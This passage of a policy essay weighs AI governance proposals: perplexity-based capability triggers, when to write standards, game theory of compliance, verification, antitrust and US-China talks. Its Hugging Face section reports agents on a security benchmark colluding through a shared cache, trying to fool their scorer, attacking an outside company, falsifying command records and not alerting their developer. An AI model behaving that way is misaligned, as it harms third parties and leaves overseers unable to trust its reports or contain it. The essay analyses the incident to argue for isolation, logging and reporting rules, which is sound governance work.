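$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{\,b/n}$$

- *n* is the number of tokens in the text.
- *b* is the total "surprise" in bits. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 adds one bit, and a token to which it gave 1/4 adds two.
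- *b/n* is the average surprise per token, which is the loss.

A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

O'Shei, an engineer who writes a personal blog, objects that the figure depends on how a model divides text into tokens. For example, two models could predict a 1,000-character text equally well but get different figures because one divides it into longer pieces.

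| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 200 |
| Total surprise | 500 bits | 500 bits |
| Perplexity | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Surprise per character | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

Model B looks worse although it is equally good, so a common limit on perplexity would be unfair. An examiner can correct for this by dividing by characters instead of tokens, as the last row shows. O'Shei's related point about the choice of text is harder to deal with. A model trained on a lot of computer code will predict code better than an equally capable one that wasn't. The companies would need a common collection of texts that none of them had seen, and somebody independent would have to run every model on it.

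Pretraining loss has one big advantage over training compute as a trigger, which is that it should still indicate how good a model is when developers have found a way to train it with less compute. Like compute, it doesn't reflect what longer reasoning or a better harness adds, and it also doesn't reflect later training.

O'Shei's main objection is that perplexity can't show what an agent will do once it has access to real systems. He would instead test the agent in isolation to see whether it completes tasks, respects the limits of its access and behaves safely. His objection is right about the decision to continue, but Pachocki's proposal also makes that decision depend on safety and control benchmarks. The loss would determine when a company had to stop for the tests. It therefore doesn't have to measure danger precisely, but the drop in loss between checks has to be small enough that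 a model can't become dangerous before the next one.

A week later, OpenAI and its leaders Altman and Brockman put the same idea in terms of human ability in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI companies to agree on these limits and require safeguards before each increase in capability.

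This is a new kind of threshold because it assumes that AI will pass the human level and tries to control how far beyond it AI goes. The available scales are badly suited to measuring that distance. A percentile in a cognitive profile stops being informative once a system outperforms everyone in the sample, and the AGI score ends at 100%. Pretraining loss continues to fall beyond that point, but it has no human reference value from which to measure the distance. Some individual tasks allow a comparison above the human level, such as the ratio of human to AI actions in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Nobody has shown how to combine such ratios into one figure for how much smarter than people a system is.

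Evidence that people can control a system at one level of ability may not hold at the next. In its safety-case guidelines, OpenAI lists emerging complexity as one reason that rigorous cases are hard to make. Smaller steps between levels would help but would require more frequent pauses. Companies would also have to accept a common limit on the ability they compete to sell, although Altman and Brockman credit competition with driving progress and preventing any one group from gaining too much power.

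Microsoft called for mandatory government testing in a December paper. Its proposal is closer to Anthropic's June framework than to OpenAI's international plan, under which each country could ignore the standards.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal and author | Trigger | Checker | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option to pause (Anthropic, June) | Left open | Developers, using verification systems that don't exist yet | None until developers or countries agree |
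| International organisation (Altman and Pachocki, June) | Left open | Left open | None until countries create it |
| Mandatory government testing (Anthropic, June; Microsoft, December) | A government test | Government | Binding; in Anthropic's version, the government can block or reverse a release |
| International forum (Altman, July) | Breaking the forum's rules | The forum, with independent experts | Loss of access to the technology |
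| Standards body (Hassabis, July; taken up by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in September) | Scores on a changing set of benchmarks | The body, with federal agencies for national security | Voluntary at first, later a condition for the US market |
| US safety requirements (Lehane, September) | A model's capabilities | Independent assessors | Binding if Congress acts |
| International standards (OpenAI, September) | Measures of RSI, points for human review, and incidents | Each government decides | None unless a country adopts them |
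| Safety cases (OpenAI, September) | Starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's senior leaders, with access for auditors | Company policy |
| Common limits (OpenAI, November) | Pretraining loss, or ability relative to people | Unclear | Agreement between companies |

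## Whether to set standards early or wait

Most of these proposals depend on standards that nobody has written yet. A committee that starts now will have to work with poor measurements of AI, but one that waits for better measurements may finish long after companies have built the systems it meant to cover. People who favor starting now and people who favor waiting both have good arguments, but they often have different kinds of standard in mind.

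### Lead time

The case for starting early rests partly on how long standards take to write. Kinniment and colleagues found that AI time horizons (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time) were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for *T* months, horizons would grow by a factor of

$$G = 2^{T/3.6}$$

The table compares this pace with the older one of a doubling every seven months.

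| Time to write or update a standard | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months, about how often Hassabis would update his tests | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 36 months, the ISO and IEC limit for reaching the approval stage | 1,000-fold | 35-fold |
| 48 months, the same limit with the longest extension | 10,000-fold | 120-fold |

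Suppose the best model has a horizon of 20 hours when a committee starts work. After 12 months at the faster pace, the best model's horizon would be 200 hours, or five working weeks. After 36 months, it would be about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work.

This calculation extends a trend and is not a forecast. Nobody has a set of ten-year tasks to check it against, and small errors grow quickly. A 10% error in the doubling time, the most that ErnestScribbler found in any reanalysis, could put the 36-month figure anywhere from about 550-fold to 2,200-fold. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon on its own internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

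A company's own timetable leads to a similar result without extrapolation. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A standard proposed in December 2026 would appear three months before that date if the committee finished it in 12 months, and 21 months after it if the committee took 36 months.

Institutions also take time to build. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that reforming existing standards bodies or creating new ones for advanced AI would take several years. They warn against assuming that people can "tack on" standardisation after researchers find safety methods that work. Glenn (2026) reasons similarly about a UN agency and argues that, because global governance of AGI will be so hard to achieve, "the sooner we start working on it the better".

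But the same calculation also supports the view that slow standards are useless. Even if work started today, a three-year project would produce a test for the systems of three years earlier. Glenn cites a 2025 estimate that AGI was three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030. Christoph's proposed agency would need five to seven years, so even if governments began now, it wouldn't be fully working until about 2032. If the AGI estimate is right, it is a reason to choose something quicker.

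The best argument against waiting is that some parts of a standard will stay useful as AI advances. A set of test tasks may be too easy within months, but a definition of a serious incident should still work when models are ten times more capable. Because standards take time to develop, there is good reason to start early on the parts that will last.

Another possibility is to slow AI development instead of speeding up standard-setting. According to Kahn, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki hopes and expects that companies will often choose to slow down until the industry has common safety requirements. If a company and its competitors all returned to the older pace of progress, the technology would change threefold instead of tenfold while a 12-month standard was being developed.

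### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, explained in 1980 why it is so hard to decide when to control a new technology. In its early stages, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but by the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design, but they couldn't have foreseen the problems of air pollution or leaded petrol. Today people know about the pollution, but the car is hard to change because cities, jobs and fuel supplies depend on it.

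People often cite the dilemma as a reason to regulate early, but it equally implies that early regulators won't know what to regulate. Collingridge thought attempts to solve this with better predictions would fail. He recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply and correct at little cost. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, adds that he also advised keeping several options open and, when nobody knows what a correction would cost, preferring options with low fixed costs. By this reasoning, a reporting form is a better first step than a licensing agency, and using several tests is better than relying on one.

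In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) objects that flexibility is expensive and that nobody can decide how much of it to pay for without some idea of what might go wrong. If people in 1908 couldn't foresee air pollution, they couldn't estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Croy argues that people can partly foresee the effects of most technologies. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could forecast its effects much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. The effects of advanced AI also seem partly foreseeable. Nobody knows what a model with a horizon of 20,000 hours would do, but some of the harms have already happened.

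### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give this account:

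1. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must use a given security flaw to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the flaw couldn't be used in that way.
2. The agents could install software from a shared repository. On 8 July some that were stuck noticed traces of others there, and one set up a message board by creating folders in the repository's cache. Over five days about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.
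3. Within hours they worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the right one for any task. But they believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI apparently hadn't implemented this check, so the agents could have cheated successfully at that point.
4. Instead, hundreds of them looked for ways to fool the scorer, with one agent handing out many of the assignments. On 11 July this work grew into the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part. They seem to have wanted clues about how the scorer worked, more than the answers themselves.
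5. Some agents learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications of this kind.

The agents often recognised that attacking a real company was outside their task. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). OpenAI paused some training in response.

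The investigation was limited mainly to 7 to 13 July, so it left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators would say if they thought it had removed anything important. The investigators acknowledge that they took care not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. That worry is understandable when access depends on an invitation, and it is a good argument for agreeing the terms of such investigations before the next incident.

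The break-in weakens the argument that standards should wait for evidence of harm, because an outside company has already been attacked. It also suggests that an early standard could, without defining AGI, require developers to check that test tasks are possible, stop agents in separate tests from communicating, keep logs that agents can't alter, and tell affected organisations promptly.

A sceptic could reply that the incident resulted from particular mistakes, which OpenAI can fix without an international standard. For example, the repository wasn't designed to keep its users apart. Rules written just after an accident also tend to fit that accident too closely. A ban on shared repositories would have closed the main route the agents used to communicate in July, but they also found others. A requirement that isolated agents be unable to exchange messages by any route would stay useful longer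 than a list of forbidden software.

Platformer, a technology newsletter, described a debate about whether lawmakers should respond to the findings by working faster on ways to control the pace of frontier AI development. The incident supports such controls less directly than it supports isolation and reporting, because it doesn't show how capable AI systems must become before development should slow down.

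### Immature measurement

The best objection to early thresholds is that the measurements keep changing. When METR revised its time-horizon tasks in January 2026, the set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results, and in May it warned that the tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A regulator that adopted a threshold based on these tasks in February would have had to recheck it in March and find a harder test by May.

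Seemingly minor choices in measurement also matter. METR uses only the times of people who completed a task, and ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account would raise the horizons by 28–47%. A model with a reported horizon of 20 hours would then have one of 26 to 29 hours, enough to cross a 24-hour threshold even though the model itself had not changed.

Arms control provides a precedent for setting a threshold before there is a reliable way to measure compliance. In 1974 the US and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, whose strength depends partly on the local rock, and the US came to suspect Soviet violations. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty entered into force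 with better verification in 1990, 16 years after it was signed.

Yet both governments had said they would observe the limit in the meantime, and their disagreement gave them a reason to improve the measurements. A rough threshold can therefore be useful if crossing it has mild consequences, such as a closer examination of the model, but it is a poor basis for a ban.

Evaluators can also standardise how they report results before anyone agrees on a pass mark. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) covers two early efforts, STREAM for reporting evaluations and AEF-1 for outside evaluators. If every developer disclosed its harness, time limits and human comparison data, regulators would be much better able to choose a threshold later.

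### Lock-in to a poor standard

A bad standard can outlast the evidence for it. Genus and Stirling give the example of Robert Kehoe, who was the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s and worked for the company that made the lead additive for petrol. His findings determined an erroneous limit for safe exposure. When one expert dominates a field, a mistaken number can look like scientific consensus. This is a danger in AI, where a few companies and evaluators have most of the relevant data.

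Users can be slow to abandon a technical standard even after it is known to have failed, as happened with Wi-Fi. The first version, from 1997, included an encryption method called WEP. In 2001 three cryptographers published a practical way to break it. IEEE approved a full replacement in 2004, but much of the existing equipment couldn't run the new encryption. In 2005 intruders got into the systems of TJX, an American retailer, probably through weakly protected Wi-Fi in its shops, and eventually stole data on at least 45 million payment cards. Canadian privacy regulators found that TJX was still relying on WEP and had taken too long to replace it.

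An AI test could become entrenched in a similar way. Lawmakers would write its pass mark into law, auditors would build a business around it, and developers would train their models to do well on it. All of them would then have a reason to resist a better test.

Waiting doesn't prevent lock-in, because companies are already setting their own thresholds and procedures, and these may become the default. Lehane argues that public standards would replace this "fragmented system of private governance". An imperfect public standard should therefore be compared with the private ones that would otherwise apply. The public standard is better if outsiders can see its flaws and get it changed.

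### False assurance

Certificates can also make a weak product look safe. In January 2010 the German security firm SySS showed that it could open encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim without the password. The drives were certified under FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment. Their encryption was strong, but the software on the user's computer checked the password and then always sent the drive the same unlocking message. SySS bypassed the check by sending that message itself. The US standards agency said its initial analysis suggested that the fault was in this software, outside the part it had certified.

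That defence would be little comfort to anyone who had lost a drive full of medical records. It would be easy to repeat the mistake with AI by certifying a model without the harness that gives it tools and memory.

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers had programmed that deception, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents tried to deceive a scorer without anyone asking them to. A system like that may pass a safety test more because it can fool the test than because it is safe.

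O'Keefe and colleagues suggest two remedies. Standards should come with an honest estimate of how much they reduce the worst risks, and companies shouldn't be allowed to conclude that a system is safe because they have completed a checklist. Companies would also have to keep looking for problems the checklist doesn't cover. These remedies would help expert buyers, but the public would probably still read "certified" as "safe". A narrower label, such as "passed these isolation tests with this harness in October 2026", would be harder to misunderstand.

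### The cost to small developers

Testing often costs the same whether a company sells one product or a million. After American companies recalled millions of toys in 2007, many because of lead paint, Congress required independent laboratories to test children's products. The tests cost little per toy for a large manufacturer, but could cost a craftsman more than he earned from a batch of fifty wooden trains. Regulators also allowed Mattel, which had sold many of the recalled toys, to use its own laboratories under safeguards. Congress eased the testing rules for small-batch makers in 2011, three years after passing the law.

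AI rules can spare small companies the heaviest duties from the start. California's law does this and Lehane's proposal would too, so cost is a weak objection to either.

The exemption will get harder to defend, though. Lehane himself expects models from elsewhere, including open ones, to approach today's frontier. A small company may then be able to build a model with the capabilities that worried regulators in the largest laboratories' models a year or two earlier. Exempting the company because of its size would leave that danger unregulated, but including it would impose the costs that the exemption was meant to avoid. Free testing tools and public funding for assessments could help with those costs.

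### Starting with definitions and incident reports

One way to act early despite uncertainty is to write a standard in stages, beginning with shared terms and reports. Cihon points out that countries have done this before. The 1985 Vienna Convention set up a framework for cooperation on the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits on chemicals two years later.

Aviation shows why reporting is a good place to start. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning TWA's pilots. In 1976 NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration set up a confidential reporting system that shares such warnings across the industry.

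AI companies need something similar. Kahn reports that evidence emerged in early September that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident the company had failed to disclose. This was little more than a week after the investigators published their findings on Hugging Face. Common definitions of an incident and its severity would make it clearer when a company has to report one, and the reports would provide the evidence that Collingridge thought was missing in a technology's early stages.

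A company can't report what it doesn't notice, so a rule that only required reports would reward companies for monitoring their agents less. A reporting standard should therefore also require tamper-proof logs and a minimum level of monitoring.

The larger danger of setting standards in stages is that the second stage never comes. Companies could support definitions and reports because these don't restrict them. To prevent this, the first standard could specify what would trigger work on requirements, such as a fixed date or a second serious incident of the same kind.

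### Expiry dates and scheduled revision

A rule with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it. This keeps a poor test from surviving through neglect, but it can also end a good rule by accident. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies from lawsuits for sharing information about cyberattacks, lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it.

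An AI company that disliked a requirement could gain by delaying its replacement until the requirement expired. It would be safer to let the test expire but keep developers' duty to get an independent assessment. If the committee hadn't agreed on a new test in time, the assessor would choose the best method available.

Scheduled revision avoids the gap. The Montreal Protocol requires its members to review their controls at least every four years, and they can tighten limits on chemicals already listed without ratifying a new treaty. Members therefore didn't need to get the limit right the first time. The original text only required developed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, but by 1992 members had agreed to end production in those countries by 1996.

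Four years would be far too long for an AI capability test. Even the 12-month interval in the table corresponds to a tenfold rise in time horizons. Fixed intervals may be the wrong approach, since progress could speed up or slow down. METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours suggests giving each test a stated range instead and retiring it once models exceed that range. Glossaries and reporting rules can stay on the slower ISO timetable, under which a first edition can remain unchanged for up to five years.

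### What to standardise now

Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct is a good guide to which standards to set early. If a committee defines "serious incident" badly, it will get too many reports or too few, notice within months and change the wording. Rules for reporting evaluations are also easy to correct. The case for setting standards early is therefore strong for terminology, incident reporting and disclosure of test methods. It is also strong for isolation, monitoring and protected logs, because July's events showed the danger and much of the remedy.

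The case for waiting is weaker for capability thresholds. A provisional threshold makes sense if it leads to closer examination or a short delay, because a mistaken 60-day delay does some harm but soon ends. Failing to delay a dangerous model may be impossible to correct, since nobody can recall a model after someone has stolen it. That could justify a temporary restriction even on uncertain evidence, as long as the rule specifies what would lift it.

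The case for setting standards early doesn't support a single pass mark for AGI, a certificate that a model is safe, or a permanent limit on capability. To adopt any of these now, a committee would have to choose among conflicting definitions and tests that soon become too easy, and companies and governments would then plan around its choice. Better measurements may make some of these standards workable later, which is a good reason to start collecting the data now.

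## Whether companies and rival states would comply

A standard works only if developers follow it, and competition gives them a reason not to. A company that takes extra time over safety will probably fall behind rivals that don't. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes the July statement in which AI company employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If they are right, developers will slow down only if others do too, and each will want to know what would make the others keep their commitments.

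### When an agreement is enough

In this invented example, two developers, A and B, can each hold back or race. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A developer that holds back alone gets 1. The example shows why the payoff for racing alone matters so much. In the tables, A's payoff comes first.

If racing alone pays 3:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
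| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back too and only 3 by racing, so A has no reason to cheat. But A will race if it expects B to race. If *p* is the probability that B holds back, A can expect 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half. A standard can therefore work without penalties if it makes clear what holding back means and gives each developer good evidence that the other is doing it.

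If racing alone pays 5:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. A gets one point more by racing, whatever B does, so A has no reason to hold back even if it trusts B completely. Both race and get 2 points each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get by holding back. Only enforcement can change this. The expected penalty for racing has to be more than one point, so if inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must be above 2, and if they catch a tenth, it must be above 10.

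Developers who face each other repeatedly can partly enforce an agreement themselves. If B responds to A's cheating by racing in every later round, A gains one point now and loses two in each round after that. This threat deters A if A values each round at least a third as much as the one before. If B takes two rounds to notice, the threshold rises to about 58%, so slow detection weakens the agreement. The threat fails if one successful cheat ends the contest, a particular worry with recursive self-improvement.

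Trust also gets harder as the group grows. Suppose cooperation in a stag hunt fails if even one developer races, and each rival is 90% likely to keep its word, independently of the others. With six rivals, the chance that they all do is 53%. With seven, it is 48%, and a cautious developer would race.

### Which game companies and states are playing

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that developers are more likely to cooperate if they would gain little by cheating and lose little by cooperating while others cheat. Both conditions depend heavily on what a standard requires. A standard for isolating agents during tests probably creates a stag hunt, because isolation is a small burden for a company and skipping it risks another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. A cap on capability looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma,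 because a company that secretly broke it could gain customers, staff and investors while its rivals waited.

The companies' public statements are weak evidence of whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Companies would say this in either game, because even in a prisoner's dilemma they prefer mutual restraint to a race (a payoff of 4 rather than 2) and gain even more if only their rivals hold back. Actions that require a company to give something up, such as letting outside inspectors see an unreleased model, are better evidence.

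Companies are easier to hold to a standard than states because a government can fine them. No comparable authority can penalise the US or China, and a large lead in AI could give either of them military superiority. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued in November that American labs had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An official who believes this would be drawn to race if China held back, and would think it very bad for the US to hold back alone.

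Even rival states face a stag hunt on some subjects, meaning that each prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. Neither government wants criminals to obtain a model that can attack power grids, and neither gains if it mistakes the other's AI accident for a deliberate attack. But if each wrongly thinks the other would cheat, both will race, even though both would have kept an agreement. Talks that correct this mistake are useful even without a treaty.

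### What outsiders can verify

Where trust isn't enough, the parties have to be able to detect cheating. Large physical things are the easiest to check.

| Subject of the agreement | Fairly easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many the main manufacturers make and ship | Who is using them, and where older ones have gone |
| Data centres | Location, size and electricity use | What the computers inside are working on |
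| Training runs | Whether a declared run matches its records and the chips used | Small runs, secret runs, and runs split between sites |
| Finished models | How a submitted model performs in a test | Secret copies, and later changes to the harness |
| Research | Published results | Unpublished ideas that make training cheaper |

A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts, including servers and cooling, which is more than 100,000 American homes use on average. A site like that is hard to hide. But 1,000 of the same chips would fit in an ordinary industrial building, which inspectors looking only for huge sites would miss. Running at 40% of their peak speed, those chips could reach the EU's compute threshold in about 290 days.

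Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) compared ten ways of detecting secret AI training or data centres in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. A country can use some of them, including satellite images, customs records and whistleblowers, without the other side's permission. Others require access for inspectors, or chips that report their own location or activity.

Shavit (2023) proposed a more direct check on training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep records of the run. An inspector could later check whether the recorded training would produce that snapshot. The scheme also needs a register of chips, because a developer could otherwise train on chips that save no snapshots.

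*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI development in six largely independent ways, ranging from security features inside chips to interviews and whistleblower programmes. But many of the technologies didn't exist yet or still needed rigorous testing. An agreement that began now would have to rely mainly on chip counts, visits to data centres and people willing to report violations. These would probably expose a large breach but couldn't rule out small ones.

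On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in other countries. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) describes limits on several countries that give Chinese companies remote access to these chips. Because chips can be used remotely, their location doesn't reveal who is using them. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it may buy, as it tried to build its own supply. If it succeeds, fewer of its chips will pass through foreign companies whose records outsiders can check. Inspectors could count chips at Chinese factories, but only if China let them in.

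### Whether the companies would write rules for themselves

Companies are more likely to follow a standard they helped write, but they may have written it to suit themselves. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Economists call this *regulatory capture*.

Companies can influence a standard by recruiting people to vote on it. In 1980 the US National Fire Protection Association considered allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code, which many states and cities adopt as law. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change. It failed by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the standards process did not shield one of the steel companies from an antitrust claim.

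Regulatory capture could make AI rules too strict or too weak. Aidan Gomez of Cohere fears that the leading companies could require tests that only a rich developer can afford. These companies could also write rules that never restrict what they do. One way to check for capture is to ask whether a standard could ever stop the companies that wrote it from doing something they wanted to do. OpenAI's proposal for international standards does poorly by this measure because it rules out licences and mandatory review before release, although the US requirements that OpenAI also supports could be much stricter.

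The companies can reply that they hold the knowledge a committee needs. They know how a frontier training run works, which safeguards have failed and what their agents did during a test. A committee without the companies might demand something impossible or miss the main danger.

Regulators need companies' technical knowledge, but depending on it is dangerous, as aviation shows. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because they understood the aircraft best. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Congressional investigators later found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about that software from the regulator.

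It would be better to require companies to supply evidence and give them a right to comment, but not a majority of the votes. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the standards to favour no company, country or business model, and the drafters to consult developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics. That is a good principle, but consultation protects outsiders much less than votes do. A committee should also publish its members' objections and pay independent experts for their time, since a company can afford to send staff to every meeting and a university usually can't.

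### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Antitrust law can protect outsiders from capture, as it did in the plastic-pipe case, but it can also discourage rivals from agreeing to slow down. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paid subscribers across the country, and argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence includes the July statement and the companies' public exchange on 12 September.

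The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to slow down, or in the complaint's words, to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also accept that companies may ask Congress, the White House or another agency for regulation.

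They will have to prove that such an agreement existed. Four executives who support the same idea in public haven't necessarily promised each other anything. If the companies did make a deal, good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that it couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

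Technical standards usually carry less antitrust risk than other agreements between competitors. US courts normally weigh a standard's benefits against the harm it does to competition, and a 2004 law limits damages against standards bodies, though it doesn't protect the companies on their committees. A shared rule that agents in separate tests can't communicate leaves companies free to compete on everything else. An agreement that nobody will release a better model before June is much riskier, because it restricts the product itself.

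Amodei foresaw the problem and wanted the US government to mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their talks. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

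There is a good case for preferring guidance to an antitrust exemption, which could protect conversations about prices or release dates as well as safety. Guidance from regulators can specify which information companies may share, but it doesn't bind judges or stop private lawsuits, so it wouldn't have prevented this one. For a limit on the pace of development, a law requiring the limit is safer, because companies don't conspire with each other by obeying the same law.

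### The talks between the US and China

A US law would not solve the problem of foreign competitors. When Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi sounded more open to limits, saying that the two countries could and should ensure that AI development is "always under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

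*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the visit ended without a formal AI agreement, but the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). Wu reports that some experts considered these steps important even though the summit produced no major breakthrough.

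The two governments used different terms for the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", but the Chinese statement has "AI" in both places (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for systems far beyond human ability. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on his term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

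Leaving "superintelligence" undefined probably does no harm in a press release, but in a binding agreement, a channel for "superintelligence incidents" might exclude every system that exists today. Neither of the quoted statements defines an incident either, so officials would have to decide whether an event like the break-in at Hugging Face qualified. A shared glossary would be a modest but useful first product of the dialogue.

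Bessent described more ambitious plans on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods fits a stag hunt well because each side can learn from the other without giving up its own models. It also carries some risk, because a detailed test for dangerous abilities can help someone who wants to build them.

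Trump's own statements that month were harder to reconcile. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation". That wording comes from White House press pool reports quoted in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

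According to a Turkish report, Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), Trump opposed "globalist" regulation rather than robust regulation. That objection might rule out any international standard, however light, whereas opposition to robust regulation could leave room for a light one.

The same day, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) interprets this to mean that no effective framework exists yet. Bessent reported the most specific result on 20 November, saying that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

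The promise of human "involvement" could mean that an officer studies the evidence and decides, or that an officer has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. An outsider can't easily tell which happened. The promise also doesn't cover how either country trains its models. It still has some value, because each government now has a public commitment to point to if the other automates its forces further.

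### Europe and countries without frontier developers

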